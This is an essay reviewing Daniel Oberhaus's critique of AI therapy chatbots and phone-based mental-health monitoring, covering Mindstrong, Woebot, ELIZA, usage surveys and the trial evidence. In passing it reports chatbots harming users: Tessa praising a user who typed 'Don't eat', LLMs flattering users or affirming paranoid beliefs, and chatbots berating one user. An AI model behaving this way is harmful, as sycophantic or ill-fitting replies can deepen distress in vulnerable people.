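# Daniel Oberhaus on therapy chatbots and AI mental-health apps

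## Daniel Oberhaus, his book and the tools it criticises

Daniel Oberhaus is a science writer who argues that companies and institutions are applying artificial intelligence to mental health before anyone has shown that it helps. In *The Silicon Shrink* (2025), he writes that most of the available systems have "vanishingly little evidence" that they improve patients' outcomes. He blames psychiatry more than the software, because in his view nobody understands mental disorders well enough to automate their detection or treatment at scale. He uses the term psychiatric artificial intelligence (PAI) for any use of machine learning to detect, diagnose or treat a mental disorder, from a chatbot that offers support to an app that looks for signs of depression in the way a person types.

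Oberhaus came to the subject as a technology reporter, first as news editor at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and then as a staff writer at WIRED, where he covered space exploration and energy. Falling Walls' *Daniel Oberhaus*, a short biography from his WIRED years, mentions that he was already writing about AI and mental health on a website called Strangemind. His first book, *Extraterrestrial Languages* (2019), was about attempts to communicate with aliens. He now runs HAUS, an agency in New York. According to Deep Tech Week's *HAUS*, a directory entry, it sells public relations, branding and web design to venture-backed startups in sectors including AI, biotech and pharmaceuticals. Because he promotes technology companies for a living, his scepticism is unlikely to come from dislike of them. None of the biographies mentions clinical training, though, so his case rests on the studies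 and people he cites, not on experience of treating patients.

The suicide of his sister Paige, about ten years earlier, prompted Oberhaus to write the book. Drayson (2025), in *The Silicon Shrink*, a review for the journal *Leonardo*, describes a note that Oberhaus found among her belongings. She had written "NO ONE KNOWS WHAT THIS IS" beside a drawing of a pile of diagnoses and traumatic events. Drayson treats those words as a symbol of the book's warning against automating the treatment of disorders that nobody fully understands. The loss also gives Oberhaus a personal stake in the question behind one of the technologies he examines: whether the data on someone's phone could reveal a crisis in time for somebody to act.

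He started writing the book in 2018, he told the host of the security podcast SecureTalk in *AI Therapy* (2025). His agent began offering it to large publishers in 2019, but they found it interesting but too narrow, a subject for university campuses. After ChatGPT came out, the subject was no longer narrow. MIT Press published the book in February 2025, so he had worked out much of the argument with an earlier generation of tools in mind.

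Outside his book, Oberhaus explains his views most fully in two long interviews, the SecureTalk conversation from February 2025 and an episode of TWiT's technology podcast *Intelligent Machines* recorded on 4 June 2025 (*Intelligent Machines 822 transcript*, 2025). The June transcript opens with a notice that it was generated by AI and may not be word for word. Woebot, a chatbot he discusses at length, appears as "Wobot" and once as "robot", and in places one speaker's remarks run into another's. The SecureTalk transcript also has errors, such as "automotive technology" where he is talking about software that reads emotions. His meaning is usually clear in both, but his exact phrases and the figures he gave from memory deserve less weight.

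Oberhaus wavers on whether AI should be used in psychiatry at all. Early in the June interview he agreed that the book's premise is that "we shouldn't be using AI in psychiatry, writ large". Later he said that he wasn't telling anyone to stop, that some people definitely benefit from chatbots, and that he thinks this is fantastic. Perhaps the stricter statement is about what companies, clinics and schools deploy, and the milder one is about what people choose for themselves. Kirkus Reviews' *The Silicon Shrink* gives the milder version, that Oberhaus does not dismiss the possibility that machines could one day do some good in this field.

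### Three kinds of tool

PAI is a broad label, and Oberhaus also writes about software that claims to recognise emotions in faces and systems that monitor school computers for signs of suicide risk. The tools that matter most to ordinary users are chatbots built to give emotional support, general-purpose chatbots that people use as therapists, and apps that infer a person's state of mind from how they use their phone.

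Woebot and Wysa are the best-known chatbots built for support. Svoboda tried both in 2023 and explained in *When Your Psychologist is an AI* how they worked at the time. Both were rule-based, meaning they could only choose from stored replies, which clinicians had approved in advance. Language-processing software broke each user's sentence into chunks to estimate its content and tone, and the program then chose a reply.

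Many of the stored replies drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. In a typical exercise, the patient writes down a thought, checks it for common distortions such as catastrophising (assuming the worst) or black-or-white thinking, weighs the evidence for it, and writes a more balanced version. It is easy to see how a programmer could automate these steps, and Oberhaus concedes that he thinks CBT is well suited to an algorithm because, as he told TWiT, a good CBT therapist gives people tools for helping themselves rather than acting as a guru.

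ChatGPT, by contrast, is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that generates each reply afresh. OpenAI did not intend it to be a therapist, but people use it as one. Oberhaus gives the example of his barber, who had only just discovered ChatGPT in May 2025 and was already using it for therapy almost daily.

Rule-based CBT chatbots and LLMs can respond very differently to the same message. Suppose someone types, "I froze in a meeting today and now everyone thinks I'm useless." A rule-based chatbot might identify work, anxiety and a claim about other people's thoughts, and send the reply its designers stored for that combination, "That sounds stressful. Could there be some mind-reading in that thought?" It would then show a couple of buttons and invite the user to rewrite the thought. An LLM might answer, "Freezing in front of colleagues feels awful. Had somebody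 just asked you a question, or did it come out of nowhere?" If the user then explains that the manager laughed, the LLM can respond to that detail, while the rule-based program carries on with the exercise unless its designers anticipated it. But if the user goes on to say that the whole office is plotting against them, the LLM could agree, because it can write replies that nobody has approved, whereas the worst the rule-based program can do is send an approved line that doesn't fit.

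Real cases support both parts of this. Svoboda found her chats with Woebot and Wysa "prescriptive and flat", with much the same response whatever she told them. An approved line can also do harm when it doesn't fit the conversation. Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association has since withdrawn, once asked a user to set a healthy eating goal. When the user typed "Don't eat", Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The more common complaint about LLMs is that they flatter users. Thomas Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News for *Your New Therapist* that the models are very good at affirming what people feel, as a friend would, whereas psychotherapy is mostly about making people face what they have been avoiding.

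Support chatbots no longer have to be rule-based, however. KFF Health News counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026, and executives said that smaller apps rely on models from OpenAI or other developers. Such an app can be marketed with the same promises as Woebot but run on an LLM, so a buyer can learn only a little about it from trials of a scripted chatbot.

Digital phenotyping doesn't require a conversation. In biology, a phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits. A digital phenotype is made up of data from a person's phone, such as typing speed, scrolling speed, location, call records and tone of voice, but not the content of what they type. Researchers collect this data from many people and look for patterns that go with a diagnosis or come before a crisis. A model can then flag the same patterns in someone new. This appeals to psychiatrists because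 they may see an outpatient for only an hour a week and depend on the patient's memory for everything in between.

Oberhaus calls the idea appealing and says he would be all for it if it worked. Drayson notes that he cites smartphone studies with promising results in detecting depression. But he thinks there is very little data behind the commercial products, and Mindstrong, a well-funded company that tried to build such a product, closed in 2023. Beyond accuracy, he worries about platforms changing what people see in response to the mood they have inferred. He borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that organisms alter their surroundings and so influence their own evolution. Digital platforms are now part of people's surroundings, so on this view whoever controls the platforms has some power to change the people.

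### ELIZA, PARRY and the 1972 demonstration

The idea of a computer therapist is nearly as old as AI research, and Oberhaus draws on that history. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that turned whatever a user typed into a question. In Svoboda's example, a user confesses to a low opinion of themselves, and ELIZA replies with a question about whether they often feel that way. Weizenbaum modelled the program on Rogerian therapists, who follow the psychologist Carl Rogers in mirroring the client's words, because a program can do that without any knowledge of the world. He wanted to study communication between people and machines and had no plan to treat anyone.

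People still treated ELIZA as a confidant. Weizenbaum's students and secretary behaved as if the program were conscious, and Oberhaus says people asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so they could talk to it alone. According to Drayson, Weizenbaum worried more about people holding intimate, therapeutic conversations with something they knew to be a machine than about the illusion itself. He argued that if society accepts such programs as good enough, it will come to see human healers as information processors too, and therapy will lose its humanity.

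Oberhaus told SecureTalk that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby dreamed of a chatbot therapist in everyone's pocket, a prospect Weizenbaum dreaded. Colby had practised psychoanalysis but, Oberhaus says, left it because it lacked scientific rigour. His program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient, so the person at the keyboard played the therapist. He built it on the psychologist Silvan Tomkins's theory that paranoia is a defence against shame. The idea was that anyone who understands a disorder should be able to model it on a computer, and could then experiment on the model instead of on patients. Trainee therapists might also practise on it.

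Colby's work on PARRY also gave him a reason for doubt, because psychiatry had few explanations of mental illness good enough to simulate. He grew increasingly critical of its diagnostic categories. Oberhaus's main argument is very close to this one, and it is striking that he could take it from Colby, who was the enthusiast. Weizenbaum's objection, by contrast, was moral and would stand even if the programs worked.

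Both programs appeared in 1972 at the first International Conference on Computer Communication, where the US Defense Department's research agency presented ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Drayson describes 36 terminals connected to 29 machines, with chess games, air traffic control, PARRY and a version of ELIZA named DOCTOR. Vint Cerf, who later helped design the internet's basic protocols, once connected the two chatbots for fun and let them talk to each other. Oberhaus prints the conversation in his book and calls it nonsense.

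None of this shows whether a modern chatbot helps anybody. Users confided in ELIZA, a program that understood nothing, so the fact that people confide in a chatbot, or like it, cannot show that it is treating them.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Survey results from 2026 differ considerably, largely because the questions differ. KFF (2026), a US health-policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The figure was 28% for those aged 18 to 29, and 30% for people without health insurance compared with 14% for people with it. Much of this use is looking things up. Only 9% of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is nearer to what Oberhaus means by using a chatbot as a therapist. Pew Research Center's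 *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives a similar share, 10%, for adults who ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing fast. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 that the research organisation RAND carried out in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had gone to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Nearly two-thirds of the chatbot users had told no one about it, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

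The figure for England is far lower. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, puts it at nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Differences in the survey questions may explain as much of the gap as differences between the countries. The figures also depend on who is surveyed. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study limited to adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

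The only worldwide figure is a rough, second-hand estimate. Insel told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT users rely on it for mental-health support. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users at the time, so that would be 40 to 80 million people. Woebot had exchanged messages with just over 1.5 million people by late 2023, according to its chief executive. Oberhaus discusses Woebot most because its makers designed it for mental-health support, but it accounts for a small part of how people now use chatbots for that purpose.

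Heavy use does not imply much faith in the tools. Younger American adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. But *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 49% of those under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while only 23% think the reverse. In the KFF poll, fewer than half (42%) of the adults who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a professional.

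## Oberhaus's argument that psychiatry is not ready for AI

"Psychiatry isn't ready for AI", Oberhaus told SecureTalk. He bases his argument on how psychiatry defines its disorders, because he expects the software to have the same technical faults, such as biased training data, in psychiatry as in any other field.

### From symptom lists to software

Psychiatrists diagnose with the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which lists the symptoms of each disorder and how many a patient must have for a diagnosis. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Two patients can both meet this threshold with only one symptom in common.

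These checklists first appeared in the manual's third edition, DSM-III, in 1980. Their purpose was to make diagnosis reliable, so that two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis. A diagnosis is valid only if it also picks out a real condition, and agreement can't establish that. If doctors defined "Monday syndrome" as being tired, irritable and late for work on Mondays, they could agree perfectly about who had it even though no such illness exists.

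Thomas Insel drew this distinction while he was running the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). In *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), a post that appeared on The Health Care Blog, he wrote that the DSM's strength was reliability and its weakness was validity. He compared it to classifying illnesses by the type of chest pain, when the same pain can have several causes that need different treatments.

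Oberhaus goes further than Insel and says that the DSM also failed to make diagnoses reliable. He jokes that 10 psychiatrists shown the same patient will give 11 answers. He also objects that committees create and abolish disorders under political pressure. By his account, post-traumatic stress disorder entered DSM-III because Vietnam veterans needed a named condition before insurers would pay for their care, while gay rights campaigners got homosexuality taken out. Lobbying could not abolish a disease like cancer. This is a fair point about how psychiatry draws its categories, but the veterans lobbied because they were suffering, and the political pressure doesn't show that any particular category fails to describe a real condition.

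A model trained on these diagnoses will inherit their faults, and Oberhaus explains why by comparing it with a program that recognises cats. If that program labels a photo "cat", anyone can see whether it is right, and a DNA test of the animal could settle a dispute. There is no such test for checking a program that reads phone data and reports depression. Its developers have to compare its output with a psychiatrist's opinion or the patient's answers to a questionnaire, so a perfect score would show only that the program reproduces those labels. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a 2026 scoping review, found that studies of depression work this way, taking their "ground truth" from patients' reports during the day or from standard symptom scales.

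Oberhaus calls this "grafting physics onto astrology". An astrologer can look up the exact positions of the planets, but that won't make the horoscope any better. Likewise, a phone can time every keystroke precisely without making the diagnosis any sounder. I think the comparison, taken literally, is too harsh on a field whose treatments include CBT, which Oberhaus himself describes as one of the most successful therapies ever.

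He finds a similar fault in software that purportedly reads emotions from faces. Decades ago, a researcher showed photographs of faces to people in Papua New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to choose the emotion each face expressed from a short list. Their answers matched Western ones. According to Oberhaus, early recognition software used the resulting index of expressions, and so relied on results that the multiple-choice format had helped produce.

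The last step of Oberhaus's argument is that a psychiatrist with a mistaken idea of depression can mislead only their own patients, whereas an app repeats the mistake for everyone who installs it. Doctors may not correct the app's mistakes. Oberhaus says radiologists have begun to doubt their own judgement because software so often finds tumours better than they do. A biopsy can settle whether a tumour is there, but psychiatrists have no similar test to settle a disagreement with an algorithm.

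### Mindstrong

Oberhaus's main example of a commercial failure in digital phenotyping is Mindstrong. Paul Dagum, a physician and data scientist, had been its chief executive since 2014, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MobiHealthNews' *Former NIMH director leaves Verily to start mental health startup*. Insel joined in 2017 as a co-founder, along with Richard Klausner, a former director of the US National Cancer Institute.

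The company's first published evidence was a small pilot, reported in Dagum's *Digital biomarkers of cognitive function* (2018). In 2014, 27 volunteers aged 18 to 34 took three hours of tests of memory, language and reasoning, and an app then logged their taps, swipes and keystrokes for seven days. Dagum picked out 45 recurring patterns, such as pressing delete twice in a row, and timed them. He applied 23 mathematical transformations to each pattern's daily timings, which gave 1,035 measurements. For each test, he trained a model on 26 people, predicted the score of the 27th, and repeated this until he had predicted everyone's score. The correlations between predicted and real scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match.

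Those are high correlations, but with 1,035 measurements and 27 people, some measurements will match the test scores by chance. Leaving one person out guards against this only if that person is left out of every step, and Dagum's description doesn't make clear whether he did this when he first screened the measurements. He called the results preliminary until someone repeated them in a new sample. The results concern cognitive tests, and the pilot did not measure mood or relapse.

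The company was soon claiming much more. Scientific American's *Can a Mood-Predicting Smartphone App Work?*, a STAT article from October 2018, reports Insel's claim that the app could detect a seven-point change on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression. Company officials said it could even predict a patient's score a week ahead. When the reporter asked which disorders it might detect, Dagum replied, "all of them". Mindstrong's website described five completed trials, but the company had not published results from any of them. Insel admitted that the company hadn't worked out how to account for other causes of slow typing, such as winter gloves or a broken hand. About 15 Californian counties still planned to spend some $60 million over four years on Mindstrong and other apps.

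Oberhaus misstated Mindstrong's funding when he told TWiT that the company raised $100 million and was the best-capitalised startup in history. Olsen, in *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations*, gives a total of $160 million, including $100 million from a single round announced in 2020. That is a lot for a mental-health startup, as Oberhaus told SecureTalk, but some startups have raised billions. In January 2023 Mindstrong announced that it would stop treating patients in March. It laid off 128 workers, and SonderMind, another mental-health company, bought its technology.

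Oberhaus says that Mindstrong never explained why it closed, and he suspects that the product didn't work. But 10 former employees, including founders, had already told Ravindranath (2023), a reporter for STAT, that they had felt intense pressure, some of it from investors, to sell a product they didn't think was ready. Dagum said that he had spent too much time on the road when he should have been in the lab. By the end Mindstrong was an ordinary counselling service. Insel, who had left in 2019, told STAT (2023) that the idea might have been right but the execution was not. The company's failure supports Oberhaus's complaint about selling tools before testing them, but leaves open whether the method could work.

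He also says that Mindstrong, which Insel co-founded, never really published data showing that its technology was effective. That is too strong if "effective" means able to track symptoms. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, from 2023, compared the phone use of the company's patients with their answers to a DSM-5 symptom questionnaire, which they filled in every 60 days. Only two of the questionnaire's 23 questions covered depression. A study of associations cannot show that the app helped anyone, so if Oberhaus meant that Mindstrong never proved a benefit to patients, I know of nothing that contradicts him.

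### What phone data can predict so far

Bipolar disorder is a natural test for digital phenotyping. Patients move between depression, mania and stable periods, so researchers can compare each patient's phone use across all three. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers 15 studies of phone use. In one year-long project, outgoing calls, the number of people contacted and screen time changed in the week or two before a depressive episode. Only missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls helped distinguish the weeks before mania. In a separate analysis, no measure of social contact significantly distinguished manic episodes from stable periods, and the effects varied with the measure and the time window.

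Research on typing, Mindstrong's speciality, is no more advanced. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, from June 2026, calls this research nascent, though it cites studies in which keystrokes helped identify worsening depression. The researchers knew of no earlier large study that had tested whether typing predicts psychiatric problems after trauma.

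A real difference between patients' good and bad weeks may still be a poor basis for an alarm. If 10 of 1,000 patients will relapse next week, an app that catches 90% of relapses and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients will send 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 11 out of 12 alerts will be wrong. Insel liked to compare Mindstrong's app to a smoke detector, but in 2018 he declined to give STAT any figures for its accuracy, saying that papers were on the way.

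Oberhaus's remark that there is "very little data" behind the idea is about right for products marketed as able to warn of a crisis. It slightly understates the research, since some signals change before some episodes.

### The surveillance economy and the "algorithmic asylum"

Oberhaus argues that because nobody knows which signals matter, developers have an incentive to collect them all. Typing speed, location or tone of voice might track depression closely, and a system that stops monitoring could miss the crisis it was built to detect. He calls the result a psychiatric surveillance economy and sees it as a new area of what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

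This monitoring also reaches people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Oberhaus lists suicide-detection software in schools, colleges, offices and prisons, and says that Facebook runs such a system on its American users but not on those in the EU. People find it hard to object, because the stated purpose is to keep them safe. He says that when he questions the monitoring of schoolchildren, he can almost sound as if he favours children killing themselves.

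His "algorithmic asylum" is an analogy with the asylums of the 19th century. Before then, communities often left people they considered mad in prisons or outbuildings. Reformers wanted asylums to heal people, and Oberhaus says they worked well for a few decades, until more people arrived than they could treat and the asylums ended up merely confining patients. He thinks digital monitoring could also turn from care into custody, and that the change would be harder to notice without physical walls.

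The analogy works better for some tools than for others. An adult who dislikes a mood-tracking app can delete it, whereas a pupil can't remove the software from a school computer. Unlike an asylum, software has no fixed number of beds, though its alerts can overwhelm the people who have to answer them, as the 99 false alarms suggest. Not knowing which signals matter doesn't by itself lead to mass surveillance. Dagum's pilot tested more than a thousand measurements on 27 people who had agreed to take part. Oberhaus's asylum would require somebody to decide to monitor people who haven't agreed, before the research is done.

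### His claims about psychiatry's record

Oberhaus supports his argument with three factual claims about psychiatry, and they hold up to very different degrees.

Oberhaus says that psychiatry has no undisputed biomarker, meaning a biological measurement that identifies a disorder, for any disease it treats. He is right about depression, schizophrenia and the other main diagnoses. Insel likewise wrote in his 2013 post that the DSM's diagnoses rest on a consensus about symptoms, not on laboratory measures. But the claim is slightly too broad for the manual as a whole, since the DSM-5 accepts a low level of the brain chemical hypocretin as evidence of narcolepsy. Diagnosing from symptoms is also not unique to psychiatry, since neurologists diagnose migraine that way.

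Oberhaus gets the second claim wrong. He told both interviewers that NIMH stopped funding studies based on DSM criteria in 2013. Insel's post announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories" and towards the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for studying functions such as memory or the response to threat across different diagnoses. Within weeks, Insel and Lieberman called the two systems complementary in *DSM-5 and RDoC*, a joint statement with the American Psychiatric Association. Five years later, Sarah Morris of NIMH told DeWeerdt (2018), in *U.S. institute maintains support for diagnoses based on biology*, that "we never stopped funding research that was focused on DSM disorders". By then, about half of the grants that one NIMH division had made since 2016 used RDoC. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still allows applicants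 to use DSM categories, though they should address the differences between patients who share a diagnosis. The mistake is common. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later*, the press in 2013 called the announcement an "abandonment" of the DSM. The error does little damage to Oberhaus's argument, which relies on Insel's criticism of the DSM and not on a funding ban.

His third claim is that psychiatry is the only field of medicine in which patients' outcomes have got markedly worse over recent decades. He cites record suicide rates, youth depression and deaths from drug overdoses. These figures describe whole populations, including many people who never saw a psychiatrist, and they depend on factors such as the drug supply and access to guns. Suicide could become more common even while patients in treatment were doing better. To show that outcomes had worsened,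 Oberhaus would need figures for recovery or relapse among comparable patients over time. His use of youth depression is also hard to reconcile with his suspicion that disorders are becoming more common because psychiatry defines them more broadly.

Insel has made a more modest claim, describing a lack of progress rather than a decline. In a 2017 interview quoted in Mad in America's *Thomas Insel Leaves the Google-Spawned Verily for a Start-Up* (2017), he said that some $20 billion of research during his 13 years running NIMH had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital admissions or recovery.

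### Prediction without an explanation

One reply to Oberhaus is that a tool can be useful before anyone understands the illness. In Every's *How AI Can Help Fix Our Brains*, the podcast host Dan Shipper argues that psychiatry should stop looking for causes and instead train models on large amounts of data to predict what will happen to a patient. His guest, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, likes the idea but points out that models of suicide risk have often failed on data they weren't trained on. He hopes much larger datasets will fix this.

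Prediction also avoids part of the cat problem, because a hospital can check whether a patient came back within 30 days, whereas nobody can check whether a patient "really" has depression as one could check a cat's DNA. In *Patient, Know Thyself*, Tom Gruber makes a related point about Mindstrong. He describes a woman with bipolar disorder and psychosis who seemed well until the app alerted her care team, after which she checked herself into hospital. He argues that developers can't build such a tool by copying experts' labels, because experts are poor at this kind of prediction. He is right that the target need not be a diagnosis, but a single success reported by an admirer of the product isn't much evidence, since we don't hear about the false alarms.

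A tool could also aim to detect distress. *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders*, a 2023 systematic review, describes a study in which Jacobson and Chung used location, social and heart-rate data to predict the hourly mood of 31 students with depression. The predictions correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.587, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation in those ratings. The students were the best available judges of how low they felt, whether or not "major depressive disorder" is a single illness.

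Insel's answer is more ambitious. He wrote in 2013 that rejecting a biomarker because it doesn't match a DSM category is like rejecting ECGs because many people with chest pain have normal ones. On this view, phone data might eventually help psychiatrists draw better categories. Oberhaus told SecureTalk that he loves that goal, but he complains that companies sell the tools as if they had already reached it.

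I find these replies convincing as a defence of research, but much less so as a defence of existing products. Developers can check their predictions against relapse and distress, but an accurate prediction helps a patient only if somebody can act on it.

The validity argument is also much weaker against CBT chatbots than against detection tools. An app that tells people they are depressed depends heavily on what "depressed" means. But helping someone question the thought that everyone at work despises them can be useful whatever the right diagnosis is, or if there is none. Oberhaus accepts that CBT works and that it suits software. His main remaining objection to a chatbot that sticks to CBT is that its makers haven't shown enough evidence, which trials can address.

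### How much AI would Oberhaus allow?

Oberhaus has said both that nobody should be using AI in psychiatry for now and that he isn't telling anyone to stop. The second position fits his reasoning better. The first would follow if every use depended on valid diagnoses, but by his own account of CBT, some don't. He did tell TWiT that users should know what they are getting, including the risks and limitations. Asked whether AI therapy could be done safely, he gave "an optimistic kind of yes".

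Some people who build these tools would accept much of this. Dagum co-chaired the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), to which Woebot's founder also contributed. Its introduction concedes that these technologies have been widely adopted even though little of the research that should ideally have come first has been done.

Oberhaus told SecureTalk he had three tests for any such tool: does it work, is it safe, and is it better than what we already have? He said he didn't know the answer to any of them, but his personal guess was "probably not". These tests are more permissive than the argument that leads up to them, because a chatbot could pass all three without a valid theory of mental illness, even while psychiatrists still disagree about what depression is.

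He would also require an algorithm to be able to explain its recommendations, as a psychiatrist has to. This is reasonable for software that influences diagnosis or medication, where a patient may want to object or get a second opinion, but it matters less for software that recommends a breathing exercise.

The third test is the hardest to apply because "what we already have" ranges from a good therapist to, for some people on waiting lists, no care at all.

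## The case for wider access, and the evidence that chatbots help

Defenders of therapy chatbots usually start with the people who get no care. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson says that the US has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist with 30 appointments a week could see fewer than 2% of them. Jacobson leads the development of Therabot, an LLM trained to deliver therapy. He says there is "no replacement for in-person care", but wants software to help people who don't get it. He made the same case in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (July 2026).

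Seeing a professional doesn't guarantee good treatment. Thomas Insel told KFF Health News that most people who need care don't get it, and that of those who do, 40% receive "minimally acceptable care". Price is another barrier. One AI therapy app charges $690 a year, which is steep for an app, but TWiT's host pays a therapist $235 an hour, so three sessions cost more than a year of the app.

Software can also reach far more people than a therapist can. As a graduate student, Jacobson wrote a mood-tracking app as a side project, and about 50,000 people installed it within a year. He said in Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025) that this was more people than he could have helped in a whole career as a psychologist.

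Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot, grew up with people turning to her parents for help, sometimes in the middle of the night, because her father was a sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous. In Should This Exist?'s *Woebot, the virtual therapist*, she compares Woebot to a sponsor because it is available at 2 a.m. to someone who can't turn even to their partner. Weekly therapy can't offer help at that hour, and Therabot's users often turned to the chatbot when they couldn't sleep.

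Darcy doesn't want Woebot to replace therapists. She compares it to a tennis ball machine, which lets people practise without spoiling their games against human opponents. Esther Perel, a couples therapist on the same programme, objected that isolated people need other people, and that self-help leaves them to cope alone. Darcy agreed that Woebot wouldn't be the solution for someone whose main problem was loneliness, so by her account some people who can't find a therapist need something a chatbot can't provide.

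Darcy had a product to sell, and Insel co-founded Mindstrong. Jacobson wasn't running a company when he spoke to Pushkin, but he was considering a for-profit structure as one way to pay for Therabot's servers and supervision. The shortage is real regardless of these interests, but they matter more when developers report how well their own products work.

### What Oberhaus concedes

Oberhaus accepts most of this. He told TWiT that about two-thirds of US counties have no practising psychiatrist, that stigma keeps people away, and that friends of his in New York can't get a therapist even though they can afford one. He also pointed out that the astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar argument in the 1970s, when he predicted computer therapists in something like telephone booths as an answer to the shortage at the time.

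At a book festival, a woman told Oberhaus that her husband had refused therapy for years. She had introduced him to ChatGPT as an easy way to start, and he took to it so well that he was now open to seeing a human therapist. This is the best outcome a defender of chatbots could hope for, but it is one story, and nobody knows how many others use ChatGPT and never go on to see a therapist.

Oberhaus also says that in 2014 the US military research agency DARPA and the University of Southern California had veterans talk to a female therapist avatar. He reports that those who believed no human was involved disclosed more, and got more value from the sessions, than those who thought a therapist was behind the avatar.

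He is right about the main idea but wrong about several details. Medical Xpress (2014) confirms that DARPA and the US Army funded the research. But for the study in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist, and the avatar gave them a screening interview that asked about matters such as sleep. Nobody received therapy. The researchers told some participants that the avatar ran on AI and others that a person in another room controlled it. They also varied whether a person actually controlled it, independently of what participants were told.

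After exclusions, the researchers had 154 participants. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and said they tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human was really in control made no difference to either measure. The researchers acknowledge that they measured how people felt about disclosing and had no objective measure of how much they disclosed.

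The veterans Oberhaus mentions may come from a later experiment. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard after a year in Afghanistan, five of whom were excluded because of technical failures. The remaining 24 reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an avatar than on the military's official health form or an anonymous version of it. In a second, larger sample that included veterans, a similar effect fell just short of statistical significance. Both samples compared the avatar with a form, so they don't show that soldiers would tell an avatar more than they would tell a therapist.

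These experiments make it plausible that people disclose more easily to chatbots, but the effect depends on their believing that nobody is watching, so it might shrink if users learned that a company could read their conversations. Disclosure is also not the same as treatment. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more secrets with chatbots than with his therapist. The chatbots also sometimes berate him or lead him to fight with his ex-wife.

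### Better than nothing?

Oberhaus responds to the access argument that "better than nothing" is itself a claim that somebody has to prove. He told TWiT that when he asks people whether they can, the answer is no: "There's no data showing that." He also asked why nobody could show him that a chatbot is at least as good as a human therapist.

He is right to ask for proof, because a chatbot could be worse than nothing. The psychiatrist John Torous told KFF Health News that people who wrongly believe they have had treatment may delay getting real treatment. Campbell's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* quotes the Psychotherapy Action Network, a therapists' group, which compares many mental-health apps to diluted antibiotics sold during a shortage. But a weak self-help exercise might still help a little, while a diluted antibiotic may leave an infection untreated. Only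 a trial can show whether a given chatbot is more like the exercise or the antibiotic.

What a trial can show depends on its comparison group. Suppose the average depression score in a group of people falls from 15 to 10 after they use a chatbot for eight weeks.

| What the comparison group gets | Their score after eight weeks | What the trial would show |
|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | 13 | Offering the chatbot is 3 points better than making people wait |
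| A leaflet | 11 | The chatbot is 1 point better than written advice |
| A therapist | 8 | The chatbot is 2 points worse than a therapist |

All three results could be true of the same chatbot. For someone who has no other care, the waiting list is the fairest comparison, although part of the 3 points may come from the hope people feel when they get something new. An insurer that wants to replace therapists with a chatbot needs the comparison with a therapist. KFF Health News found an app advertised as relieving anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, with no comparison specified.

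Researchers usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The average chatbot user ends up better off than roughly 62% of the comparison group if the effect is 0.3, and about 82% if it is 0.9.

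### The 2017 Woebot trial

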